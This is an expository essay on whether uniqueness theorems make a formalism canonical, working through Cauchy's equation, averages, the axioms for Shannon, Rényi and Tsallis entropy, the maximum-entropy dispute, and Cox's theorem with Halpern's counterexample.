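# Axiomatic uniqueness theorems as evidence that a formalism is canonical

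## What a uniqueness theorem proves and what it leaves open

A uniqueness theorem proves that only one object, usually up to a choice of unit, satisfies a stated list of axioms. Famous examples single out Shannon entropy as the measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution, the probability calculus as the rules for degrees of belief, and expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much an agent values the outcomes) as the quantity to maximize when choosing under risk. People who cite these theorems often also conclude that the formalism is canonical, meaning that the concept itself determines it and any adequate alternative is the same thing in other notation. If they are right, using a rival formula is a mistake. Otherwise, the formula is one choice among several, though it may still be convenient.

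An axiom is a statement that a theory assumes without proof. In *Axioms in Mathematical Practice*, Schlimm (2013) argues from a wide range of historical cases that mathematicians use axioms more freely than the traditional picture of self-evident truths suggests, and that the same list can either describe something already understood or stipulate what a term means. If axioms for "uncertainty" describe a notion that people already have, a uniqueness theorem is informative about that notion. If they stipulate a meaning, the theorem shows what follows from the stipulation, and anyone who meant something else by the word can ignore it.

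A representation theorem proves that anything satisfying certain axioms behaves as if it followed a certain formula. For example, axioms about preference concern only which options an agent prefers to which others, and the theorem constructs numbers that reproduce those preferences. The theorem does not show that these numbers help produce the agent's choices.

Such theorems rarely determine the numbers completely. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, explains the remaining freedom through scales of measurement. Mass is unique up to the choice of unit. Going from kilograms to pounds multiplies every value by about 2.2, so an object twice as heavy as another stays twice as heavy. Everyday temperature scales also leave the zero point open, so "twice as hot" has no fixed meaning. For example, 20 °C is double 10 °C, but the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. A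 formula with this kind of freedom can still be called canonical, provided that nobody draws conclusions that depend on the unit or the zero.

How well a uniqueness theorem supports the stronger claim that a formalism is canonical depends on whether the theorem is valid, whether its axioms are plausible independently of the result they lead to, and whether the formula captures the intended concept.

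A proof can be invalid because it uses assumptions beyond its stated axioms. Schlimm's example is the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, where Euclid assumes that two overlapping circles intersect. By present logical standards, this does not follow from his axioms.

Mathematics alone cannot settle the question about concepts. Eagle (2006), in *Mathematics and Conceptual Analysis*, sets out a method that begins by collecting platitudes, the statements about a concept that any competent user finds obvious. The analyst then makes a conceptual claim, that the concept is whatever satisfies the platitudes, and a separate substantive claim, that some particular thing satisfies them. A uniqueness theorem can establish the mathematical counterpart of the substantive claim and show that nothing else qualifies, but it does not support the conceptual claim. Eagle also allows for concepts that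 two things satisfy equally well (the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite) and for concepts that nothing satisfies completely, where philosophers may disagree about which candidate comes closest.

Shannon's uniqueness proof for entropy is valid, but entropy can still be the wrong measure for a particular use. Ecologists commonly use it to measure biological diversity. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, retells the botanist Lou Jost's observation that a plague can exterminate 90% of species and lower this "diversity" by only 17%. The entropy of equally common species is the logarithm of their number, so if a million such species fall to a hundred thousand, the logarithm to base 10 falls from 6 to 5. Entropy still ranks communities sensibly as more or less diverse, but for percentage changes Jost recommends its exponential, which in this case is the number of species.

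### Cauchy's equation

Many uniqueness proofs come down at some step to solving one equation,

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y),

which Augustin-Louis Cauchy analysed in 1821. A price without bulk discounts behaves this way: the price of two purchases together is the sum of their separate prices. Every function of the form f(x) = cx, with c constant, is a solution. The interesting part is what it takes to show that there are no others.

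Setting x = y = 0 gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) = 0. Setting y = −x then gives f(−x) = −f(x), and applying the equation repeatedly to a sum of n copies of x gives f(nx) = n f(x). Since n copies of a fraction m/n add up to m, n f(m/n) = f(m) = m f(1). Dividing by n gives f(m/n) = (m/n) f(1), so the equation alone implies that f(q) = q f(1) for every rational number q.

However, the equation alone does not determine f(√2) from f(1), because adding and dividing whole numbers never produces √2. Determining it requires a regularity assumption, a technical condition that excludes irregular solutions. Continuity is enough because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any real number, so a continuous function that equals cx on the rationals equals cx everywhere. Monotonicity is also enough. If f never decreases, then f(√2) lies between 1.41c and 1.42c, because √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42.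 Taking more decimals leaves c√2 as the only possible value.

Without any such condition, Cauchy's equation has other solutions, and part of one is easy to write down. Let f(a + b√2) = a for all rational a and b. This function satisfies the equation, with f(1) = 1 and f(√2) = 0. But inputs arbitrarily close to zero can have arbitrarily large outputs. For example, f sends 99 − 70√2, which is about 0.005, to 99, and 577 − 408√2, which is about 0.0009, to 577.

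*Characterizations of derivations* (2019) says that the existence of such a function on all the real numbers was an open problem for many years, until Georg Hamel solved it in 1905. Hamel used a set of real numbers, now called a Hamel basis, such that every real number is a finite sum of rational multiples of its members in exactly one way. The function f can take any values on the basis, and the equation then determines its values everywhere else. Istrate (2026) notes in *On the Cauchy-Hamel Continuity of Real Functions* that every solution other than f(x) = cx is discontinuous at every point, and that its values on any interval, however short, come arbitrarily close to every real number. Istrate adds that these functions also appear in mechanics when one drops continuity from the axioms for the parallelogram rule, which combines two forces into one.

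A uniqueness theorem loses little generality by assuming a regularity condition that excludes the nonlinear solutions of the Cauchy functional equation, because nobody can exhibit such a solution. *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it* (Reem 2010) surveys conditions that are each sufficient to force f(x) = cx, and some are extremely weak. Gaston Darboux assumed only that f is bounded on some interval, and Maurice Fréchet and several later authors assumed only that f is measurable. Leinster remarks that every function for which anyone has ever written an explicit formula is measurable. Hamel's construction of the nonlinear solutions relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to build them. Leinster cites a 1970 theorem of Robert Solovay by which one may consistently assume, if one gives up that axiom, that all functions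 are measurable and hence that all solutions have the form cx.

A small change to Cauchy's equation produces the logarithm. Suppose that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for all positive x and y, and write g(u) = f(eᵘ). Then g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v), which is Cauchy's equation, so any of the regularity conditions gives g(u) = cu and therefore f(x) = c log x. Choosing c means choosing the base of the logarithm, and so the unit. The logarithm in Shannon's theorem arises this way because the probabilities of independent events multiply, while the information they carry is supposed to add.

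The same equation, f(mn) = f(m) + f(n), behaves differently on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., where one can choose f freely for each prime and the equation fixes the other values. For example, let f(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so that f(12) = 2 and f(3) = 0. This solution looks nothing like a logarithm, and defining it doesn't require the axiom of choice. Paul Erdős proved that c log n is the only solution if f never decreases. The proof compares powers. Because 3¹² = 531,441 exceeds 2¹⁹ = 524,288, 12 f(3) must be at least 19 f(2), and because 3⁵ = 243 is less than 2⁸ = 256, 5 f(3) can be at most 8 f(2). Unless f is zero throughout, f(3)/f(2) must therefore lie between 1.583 and 1.6, and higher powers narrow the range toward log 3/log 2, about 1.585. Monotonicity thus excludes functions that are easy to compute. It may well be a reasonable requirement for a measure of information,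 but calling it a technicality would hide the need to argue for it.

### Three averages of 2 and 8

Assumptions other than regularity can also introduce a choice. With averages, for example, an axiom that seems natural can determine the answer by itself.

In 1930 Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently characterized a large family of averages. Marichal gives their conditions: the mean is continuous, does not depend on the order of the numbers, rises whenever any of the numbers rises, and equals x if all the numbers equal x. They also required decomposability, which means that replacing some of the numbers by copies of their own mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. The functions that meet all of these conditions are exactly the quasi-arithmetic means. To compute one, apply a continuous, strictly monotonic function f to each number, take the ordinary average of the results, and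 undo f. (The median falls outside the family, since raising the largest number need not raise it.)

So the axioms allow a family of means, with one member for each essentially different f. These means give widely different values for 2 and 8. Three further conditions narrow the choice. Under scale invariance, multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant multiplies the mean by the same constant. Under shift invariance, adding a constant to all the numbers adds the same constant to the mean. Symmetry under reciprocals requires the mean of 1/x and 1/y to be the reciprocal of the mean of x and y.

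| Mean | f | Mean of 2 and 8 | Scale invariance | Shift invariance | Symmetry under reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 1/x | 3.2 | yes | no | no |
| Geometric | log x | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Arithmetic | x | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Quadratic | x² | 5.83 | yes | no | no |
| Exponential | eˣ | 7.31 | no | yes | no |

Nagumo proved that the only scale-invariant quasi-arithmetic means of positive numbers are the power means, whose generating function f is a power of x, and their limiting case, the geometric mean. Requiring shift invariance as well leaves only the arithmetic mean. Shift invariance alone would not have been enough, because, as *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014) records, it also admits the exponential means.

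Suppose we instead add symmetry under reciprocals to scale invariance. Taking reciprocals turns the power mean with exponent α into the one with exponent −α. For unequal numbers, a larger exponent always gives a larger mean, so the two agree only in the limiting case α = 0, which is the geometric mean. The answer is then 4. Both results are uniqueness theorems, and they share most of their axioms. No quasi-arithmetic mean satisfies all three conditions, so imposing them together does not resolve the conflict.

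Which extra axiom is right depends on what the numbers represent. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so shift invariance is hard to reject for temperatures in Celsius. For exchange rates, the choice between euros per dollar and dollars per euro seems arbitrary, so symmetry under reciprocals is attractive. Sometimes neither axiom fits. Someone who walks 8 km at 2 km/h and another 8 km at 8 km/h covers 16 km in five hours, so their average speed is 3.2 km/h, the harmonic mean of the two speeds.

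Marichal quotes Oscar Chisini's definition of a mean as the number that can replace each of the given numbers without changing some chosen total. This gives the arithmetic mean if the total is a sum, the geometric mean if it is a product, and the harmonic mean if it is a sum of reciprocals. The word "average" does not determine the total, so it seems wrong to call any one of these formulas canonical for averages in general, though each may still be canonical for a more specific concept.

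*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) extends the theorem of Kolmogorov and Nagumo to methods of pooling probability forecasts. Its stated aim is to show that a certain class of methods is natural because it is exactly the class that satisfies a natural set of axioms. This argument supports calling the methods natural only to the extent that the axioms are natural.

In the extreme case, an axiom simply states the result, and the uniqueness theorem is true but worthless as evidence. For example, exactly one function satisfies the axiom that the mean of n numbers is their sum divided by n. Requiring instead that replacing every number by the mean leave the sum unchanged looks more like a principle, but it only means that n times the mean equals the sum, which is the same formula before the division. Marichal warns that some characterizations rest on conditions that contain the result explicitly,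 and others on purely technical conditions with no clear interpretation.

The line is not very sharp, because in every uniqueness theorem the axioms, taken together, are logically equivalent to the formula they single out. Some of these theorems are still informative because a person can judge each axiom separately, without knowing what they imply together, and may accept them all before being surprised by the result.

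### Ways of testing a claim of uniqueness

Six tests help to separate theorems that support calling a formula canonical from theorems that do not.

- Weaken an axiom, and see which other formulas satisfy the list that remains.
- Expose hidden assumptions by checking whether the proof needs conditions, such as continuity or a rich enough supply of cases, that the list omits or passes off as technical.
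- Compare axiom systems, since an equally plausible list may single out a different formula.
- Change the domain, because a result that holds for all real numbers may fail for whole numbers.
- Look for circularity by asking whether anyone would accept the decisive axiom without already accepting the formula.
- Consult evidence from outside the proof, including whether people accept the axioms when they face actual choices.

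## Shannon entropy and the families that appear when its axioms are weakened

Suppose someone knows only the probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ of an event's possible outcomes. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked whether a single number H(p₁, ..., pₙ) can measure how uncertain that person is about the outcome. He required H to have three properties.

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in H.
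- Growth: for n equally likely outcomes, H increases with n.
- Grouping: if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole equals H for the first choice plus H for the second, weighted by the probability that the second takes place.

Shannon proved that the only such measure is

H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is a positive constant that amounts to a choice of unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

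To illustrate grouping, Shannon took three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can produce them by flipping a fair coin, stopping on heads, and on tails choosing between the other two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The second choice occurs half the time, so grouping requires

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

The formula gives 1.459 bits on the left. On the right it gives 1 + ½ × 0.918, which is also 1.459.

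The proof starts with the uncertainty A(n) of n equally likely outcomes. Choosing one of mn such outcomes is the same as choosing one of m groups of n and then one member of that group, so the grouping axiom gives A(mn) = A(m) + A(n). This is the whole-number analogue of Cauchy's equation. Because A(n) must increase with n, the only solutions are A(n) = K log n, by the same comparison of powers that proves Erdős's theorem.

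Rational probabilities come next. Imagine six equally likely balls, of which three are red, two green and one blue. Drawing a ball amounts to drawing a colour, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then a ball of that colour. Grouping therefore gives

log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1.

In bits this is 2.585 = H + 1.126, so H is again 1.459. The same argument works for any probabilities with a common denominator, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

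The uniqueness of Shannon entropy depends mostly on the grouping axiom, and in particular on its weights. These weights make sense if H is meant to be the average uncertainty that remains as the outcome becomes known in stages. It is less clear that the everyday notion of uncertainty requires this kind of average.

### Shorter lists of axioms

In 1956 D. K. Faddeev found a simpler list of axioms. He required that H not depend on the order of the outcomes, that H(p, 1 − p) be continuous in p, and that grouping hold whenever a single outcome is split into two. He dropped the growth condition, which may seem surprising because A(mn) = A(m) + A(n) holds not only for the logarithm but also for the function that counts how many times 2 divides n.

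What excludes this function is a link between neighbouring whole numbers. To choose among n + 1 equally likely outcomes, one can first ask whether the answer is the last one, and then choose among the other n if it is not:

A(n + 1) = H(1/(n + 1), n/(n + 1)) + (n/(n + 1)) A(n).

As n increases, the first term approaches the uncertainty of an outcome that is certain, which is zero, so the difference between A(n + 1) and A(n) also approaches zero. The factor-counting function fails this test, since it equals 20 at 2²⁰ and 0 at the next number. Alfréd Rényi showed that only multiples of log n pass, so the growth condition is redundant for entropy.

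The continuity axiom is not redundant. For rational probabilities, we can replace −log₂ p in Shannon's formula with the number of times 2 divides the denominator of p minus the number of times it divides the numerator, and the result still satisfies grouping exactly. It gives 2/3 for (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the two-stage calculation agrees, with 1 for the coin plus half of −2/3 for the second choice. The negative uncertainty of the second choice is absurd, but grouping alone does not rule it out.

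In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011), Baez, Fritz and Leinster start from the information that a process loses when it merges outcomes. They assume that the loss varies continuously, that the losses of successive steps add up, and that if one process runs with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, the loss is λ times the first loss plus 1 − λ times the second. The loss must then be a constant times the drop in Shannon entropy. In the running example, merging the outcomes with probabilities 1/3 and 1/6 loses 0.459 bits and merging the remaining two loses one bit, for a total of 1.459 bits, the entropy of the original distribution.

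Baez and colleagues point out that none of their hypotheses hints at the function p log p. This is an advantage because it makes the axioms easier to judge without knowing which function they produce. However, their proof derives grouping from the coin condition, which uses the same kind of probability weight. Someone who doubts that uncertainty should be averaged in proportion to probability has roughly the same reason to doubt both.

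### Other weights and other averages

Suppose that we weight the second choice by p^q instead of p, for some fixed number q. Furuichi, in *A generalized Faddeev's axiom and the uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy*, shows that Faddeev's axioms with this one change again single out a formula, up to a constant factor:

S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q)/(q − 1).

In 1988, Constantino Tsallis proposed an entropy for statistical mechanics that physicists call Tsallis entropy, although Havrda and Charvát had published nearly the same formula in 1967. Tsallis entropy approaches Shannon entropy, measured with natural logarithms, as its parameter q approaches 1.

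For q = 2 and the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the formula gives 1 − (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36) = 0.611. The modified rule gives the same value, 0.5 + ¼ × 0.444 = 0.611, where 0.5 comes from the coin and 0.444 from the second choice. Shannon's rule would weight the second choice by ½ instead of ¼.

The weight is ¼ because the Tsallis entropy of order 2 is the probability that two independent draws have different outcomes. The second choice can make two draws differ only if both reach it, which happens with probability ½ × ½. Squared weights, rather than Shannon's, are therefore correct for an ecologist who wants to know how often two randomly chosen animals belong to different species. Patil and Taillie used the Tsallis family to measure biological diversity in 1982, before Tsallis's paper.

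Tsallis entropy does not have additivity, the property that the uncertainties of independent sources add. At order q = 2, two fair coins each have a Tsallis entropy of 0.5, but together they have 0.75. In general, the joint entropy of two independent sources is the sum of their entropies plus (1 − q) times their product (Furuichi, 2005, *On uniqueness theorems for Tsallis entropy and Tsallis relative entropy*).

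One can also keep additivity and give up grouping. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, and Shannon entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In the running example, the surprises are 1, 1.585 and 2.585 bits. Nothing so far rules out a different kind of average, such as another quasi-arithmetic mean.

Additivity restricts the choice. Combining a source with a fair coin adds exactly one bit to every surprise, and it must also add one bit to the average. That is an instance of shift invariance, which among the quasi-arithmetic means admits only the arithmetic mean and the exponential means. The arithmetic mean gives Shannon entropy and the exponential means give the family that Rényi introduced in 1961,

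R_q = log(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q).

The example has a Rényi entropy of 1.363 bits at order 2. Amigó, Keller and Unakafova (2022) note in *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* that Rényi entropy never increases as the order q increases. As q approaches 0, it approaches Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, which is 1.585 bits here. As q increases without limit, it approaches min-entropy, the surprise of the most likely outcome, which is 1 bit here.

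Rényi entropy can violate subadditivity, the condition that the entropy of a pair is never more than the sum of the entropies of its parts. For example, two lamps might never be on together, with each on with probability 1/4 and both off with probability 1/2. At order 2, the Rényi entropy of each lamp is 0.678 bits and that of the pair is 1.415 bits, which is more than twice as much. This seems hard to reconcile with the word "uncertainty". Uncertainty about the pair should not exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each lamp, especially when the state of one lamp gives information about the other.

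In 1974 János Aczél, Bruno Forte and Che Tat Ng proved that a measure must be a weighted sum of Shannon and Hartley entropy, with nonnegative weights, if it does not depend on the order of the outcomes, ignores impossible outcomes, is additive for independent sources and is always subadditive. Hartley entropy is not continuous, because it jumps from 1 to 1.585 bits when a third outcome is added to two possible ones, however improbable the third is. Requiring continuity therefore leaves only Shannon entropy.

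| Entropy | Value for (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | Shannon's grouping | Additive | Subadditive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.459 bits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hartley | 1.585 bits | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.363 bits | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.611 | no | no | yes | yes |

This theorem seems better evidence for Shannon entropy than Shannon's own theorem, because none of its axioms specifies how to weight the entropy of a second choice. A person can accept additivity and subadditivity without thinking of entropy as an average.

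These axioms do not suit everything people call uncertainty. Suppose somebody gets one guess at the state of the lamps. The best guess about either lamp alone is right with probability 3/4, and the best guess about the pair is right with probability 1/2, lower than the 9/16 it would be if the lamps were independent. The min-entropy is therefore 0.415 bits for each lamp and one bit for the pair, which is more than the sum for the two lamps. This violates subadditivity, but it is appropriate for measuring how hard it is to guess correctly the first time.

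### The dispute over maximum-entropy inference

Scientists also use entropy to infer probabilities from incomplete data. Many distributions usually fit the data. The maximum-entropy method, which Edwin Jaynes developed in 1957, selects the one with the highest entropy, with the aim of assuming as little as possible beyond what is known.

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to determine which entropy one should maximize, using axioms about inference rather than about what entropy measures. They required the method to give a unique answer that does not depend on how one labels or describes the outcomes. The answer also had to be the same whether one treats separate subsets of outcomes, or independent systems, together or apart. They concluded that only Shannon entropy, or a function with the same maxima, meets these conditions.

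In *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) used this result against Tsallis entropy. In their short derivation, the subset axiom implies that the entropy is a sum Σ f(pᵢ) over the outcomes. If the data constrain two systems separately, at the maximum the derivative f′, evaluated at a joint probability, equals a term for the first system plus a term for the second. If the joint probability is also the product of the separate probabilities, f′ turns products into sums, so it must be a logarithm, and f is −p log p apart from terms that do not affect the maximum.

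Suppose we know only that each of the two lamps is on with probability 1/4. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives the product rule, so both lamps are on with probability 1/16. Maximizing the Tsallis entropy of order 2 instead makes the lamps mutually exclusive, even though we have no data about any connection between them. Each lamp is then on alone with probability 1/4, and both are off with probability 1/2, as in the earlier example.

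Tsallis replied that nonadditive entropies are meant for strongly correlated systems, which fall outside the assumptions of Shore and Johnson. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015) answered in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment on our "Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions"* that correlations should enter through the data. For example, maximizing ordinary entropy with the measured correlations between spins as a constraint gives the Ising model of a magnet. They had made a similar point in the earlier paper about power laws, a main attraction of Tsallis entropy. Maximizing ordinary entropy also yields a power law if the data fix the average of a logarithm.

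Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, dispute the theorem itself. They build on Jos Uffink's 1995 result that the Shore–Johnson axioms allow one to maximize (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)) for any positive q. For a fixed q, the Rényi and Tsallis entropies are both increasing functions of this quantity, so they lead to the same inference, and the axioms admit both families in full. Bağcı, in *Some remarks on Rényi relative entropy in a thermostatistical framework*, had argued that Rényi's family fails the axioms because its version with a prior distribution is not a sum of the required form. But only a logarithm outside the sum keeps it from having that form, and the logarithm does not affect which distribution the method selects.

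According to Jizba and Korbel, Shore and Johnson's uniqueness proof goes wrong in its use of the axiom about independent systems. Shore and Johnson took the axiom to imply that joint probabilities are products whenever the data do not connect the systems. But having no information about a connection is different from knowing that there is none. Singling out Shannon entropy requires a further axiom, which Jizba and Korbel call strong system independence.

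In the lamp example, the disputed answer preserves the probability of 1/4 for each lamp separately. It violates the axiom only if the axiom also covers the joint probabilities. Jizba and Korbel seem right that the product rule is an extra assumption, but it is a very sensible one when the data contain no information about a connection, and they describe it as often reasonable.

Their argument that it can fail comes from quantum physics. They consider two quantum particles for which only b, the average result of a certain joint measurement, is known. When b lies between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximizing Shannon entropy yields an entangled state, whose correlations no separate description of the particles can reproduce, even though an unentangled state fits the same datum. This does not happen when the entropy maximized has q of 2 or more. So the standard method can also infer connections that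 the data do not require. However, the measurement involves both particles at once, so the data do not constrain each system separately, and the example does not show that the product rule is wrong for the lamps.

The disagreement has continued. *Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (2018) accepted that the usual inferences with Tsallis entropy are biased. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson*, reformulated the axioms of information theory with the generalized arithmetic of Kolmogorov and Nagumo, and found that the reformulated axioms admit the same class of entropies as Uffink's theorem.

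Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, claim to restore uniqueness, starting from the principle that equivalent formulations of a problem should lead to the same answer. They say that the basic form of this principle leaves a very broad class of methods. Two further independence requirements reduce this class, first to a one-parameter family and then to a single method, which for a uniform prior is maximizing Shannon entropy. The last requirement concerns changes in the weights given to outcomes, and they say that no Shore–Johnson axiom covers it. If their proof is correct, it identifies the missing assumption more precisely, but someone who wants to use Tsallis entropy can still reject that assumption.

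Shannon entropy also arises from counting, without such axioms. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews the argument, which goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann. For a large number n of independent draws, the number of sequences with outcome frequencies p₁, p₂, ... is roughly 2^(nH), where H is the Shannon entropy of those frequencies in bits. If every sequence is equally likely, the frequencies with the highest entropy are therefore by far the most probable.

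Suppose each lamp was on for four of 16 nights. For each choice of the first lamp's nights, there are 1,820 ways to choose the second lamp's. In 880 of them, both lamps were on together for exactly one night, as the product rule predicts, and in 495 they were never on together. As the number of nights grows, the proportion of arrangements close to the product rule approaches 100%.

This counting argument supports Shannon entropy for repeated independent trials. If interactions or past events make some sequences impossible, the count changes, and Korbel shows that other entropies can result. He concludes that the structure of the system should guide the choice of entropy. This seems more useful than a general verdict on the axioms, because one can check whether a particular system meets the conditions for the count.

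### What the coding theorem adds

Directly after stating his uniqueness theorem, Shannon wrote that the theorem and its assumptions are "in no way necessary for the present theory". He included it mainly to make his definitions plausible, and expected their real justification to come from their implications.

The most important of these implications concerns how many binary digits are needed to encode a message. Suppose a source produces the letters a, b and c independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A message of 1,000 letters will very probably contain about 500 a's, 333 b's and 167 c's. Any particular message of this kind has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁴⁵⁹, so there are roughly 2¹⁴⁵⁹ of them, and about 1,459 binary digits are enough to give each its own number. There are about 2¹⁵⁸⁵ possible messages in all, but the others are so improbable that giving them longer codes barely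 increases the average code length.

By Shannon's source coding theorem, a suitable code can bring the average number of binary digits per letter as close to H as one likes, but no code that allows the receiver to recover the message can average less than H. Coding the three letters separately as 0, 10 and 11 takes 1.5 digits per letter on average. Coding blocks of letters brings the average closer to the entropy, 1.459. A bound given by Amigó and colleagues implies that the best code for blocks of N letters exceeds the entropy by less than 1/N digits per letter. A simple code sometimes reaches the limit exactly. For four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, Shannon used the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average 1.75 digits per letter, the same as the entropy.

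None of Shannon's three axioms refers to codes, messages or lengths, so the coding theorem adds a link between the formula and something engineers can measure. It also gives the unit a meaning, since a source with twice the entropy takes twice as many digits to store. The Rényi entropy of order 2 for the three-letter source is 1.363 digits per letter, but no code can store the source in so few digits.

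Shannon's measure also gives the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. If a channel carries 1,000 random binary digits per second and 1% of them arrive wrong, the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. Shannon calculated that identifying them would take another 81 bits per second, so the rate is 1,000 minus 81, or 919 bits per second. Counting only the correct digits would give 990, which is too high. If half the digits are wrong, Shannon's rate is zero, because the receiver could do as well by flipping coins, whereas counting the correct digits would still give 500.

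These results are better evidence for the formula than its derivation from the axioms, at least for communication, because an engineer who rejects the grouping axiom still cannot build a shorter code. However, they depend on measuring a code by its average length. In 1965 L. L. Campbell considered a measure that grows exponentially with the length of a code word, so that a few very long words matter a great deal. The limit is then a Rényi entropy of order less than 1. Average length is the natural measure when every digit takes the same resources to store or send, and in that case the limit is the Shannon entropy.

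## Cox's theorem and the assumptions its proof needs

Entropy formulas take the probabilities of outcomes as given. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to justify the rules of probability themselves. He argued that any reasonable way of measuring plausibility by real numbers is probability after a change of scale. He meant the argument to rest on common sense about reasoning rather than on long-run frequencies, so that it would also cover events that happen only once.

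Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, starts from two axioms:

- The plausibility of a statement on given evidence determines the plausibility of its negation on the same evidence.
- The plausibility of A on given evidence, and the plausibility of B on that evidence together with A, determine the plausibility of "A and B".

One of his examples is a medieval travel writer's report that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. The report is plausible only if it is plausible that the author wrote from memory rather than imagination (A). It must also be plausible, given A, that his memory was reliable (B), and, given A and B, that he or his informants had really seen the Ark (C).

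### From conjunction to multiplication

By the second axiom, there is some function F for which

plausibility of "A and B" = F(plausibility of B given A, plausibility of A).

Let z be the plausibility of A, y that of B given A, and x that of C given both. One can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two ways. Joining A and B first gives F(x, F(y, z)), and joining B and C first gives F(F(x, y), z). The statement is the same either way, so

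F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

A function with this property is associative, like addition and multiplication.

Repeated coin tosses show why associativity leads to multiplication. Let hₙ be the plausibility that n fair coins all land heads. However one groups the tosses, F(hₘ, hₙ) = hₘ₊ₙ. If we relabel each hₙ as (1/2)ⁿ, F becomes multiplication on these values. Other plausibilities lie between them, and a regularity assumption extends the rule to those too, much as in Cauchy's functional equation. Cox assumed that F was differentiable, differentiated the associativity equation and integrated the result.

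The relabelling can make the product rule hard to recognize. For example, someone who measures plausibility in odds gives heads on a fair coin the value 1. On this scale F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y), so the value for two heads is 1/3. Replacing each x by x/(1 + x) turns odds into probabilities and F into multiplication.

Let S be the function that takes the plausibility of a statement to that of its negation. Negating twice restores the original statement, so S(S(x)) = x. Cox derived a second equation for S from the product rule and showed that together they require xʳ + S(x)ʳ = 1 for some constant r. With r = 2, heads on a fair coin would have a plausibility of 0.707, whose square is the usual 0.5. Raising every plausibility to the same power preserves the product rule, so r is arbitrary, and Cox set it to 1 for convenience. The sum rule follows because "A or B" is the negation of "neither A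 nor B".

If the proof is sound, probability is canonical in a strong sense. Odds and squared probabilities still work, but they are other notations for the same thing.

### A counterexample with twelve points

The two axioms are not sufficient. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, recalls an example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which the plausibility of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values that F combines. The minimum is associative, but no change of scale can turn it into multiplication, because min(x, x) = x for every x.

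Requiring F to rise strictly whenever either argument does excludes the minimum. There is a good reason for this requirement: with the minimum, a chain of ten doubtful steps would be as plausible as its weakest step. Cox gives the example of a bank statement, where more entries mean a greater chance that a slip in one of the sums has made the final balance wrong.

Halpern's own example, first presented in 1996, is harder to exclude. He took twelve points in four groups of three and gave each point a weight. The groups have very different total weights, but only the proportions within each group matter here. In the first group the weights are 3, 2 and 6. The first point has 3/5 of the weight of the first two, and the first two have 5/11 of the group's weight, so the first point has 3/11 of the group's weight. This gives one value of F, and the other groups give three more.

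| Weights | First point given the first two | First two given all three | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Only the last entry departs from ordinary probability. Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from the first point of the fourth group to the second when the evidence leaves all three of the group's points possible, and uses the original weights when the evidence excludes any of them.

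If F were associative, F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) would equal F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19). According to the table, the first is F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 and the second is F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. So F is not associative, and no change of scale can turn it into multiplication.

In other respects these beliefs are well behaved. The plausibilities of mutually exclusive events add up, S(x) is 1 − x, and one can choose an F that is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive values.

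The faulty step is the inference that F is associative everywhere. Cox's argument shows this only for values x, y and z that occur together in a chain of statements, like the three about the Ark. In Halpern's domain, 3/5 and 5/11 occur together, and so do 5/11 and 11/19, but no chain contains all three. Continuity was enough to settle Cauchy's equation, but smoothness does not make F associative everywhere, because a finite domain fixes F at only finitely many points and many smooth surfaces can pass through those points.

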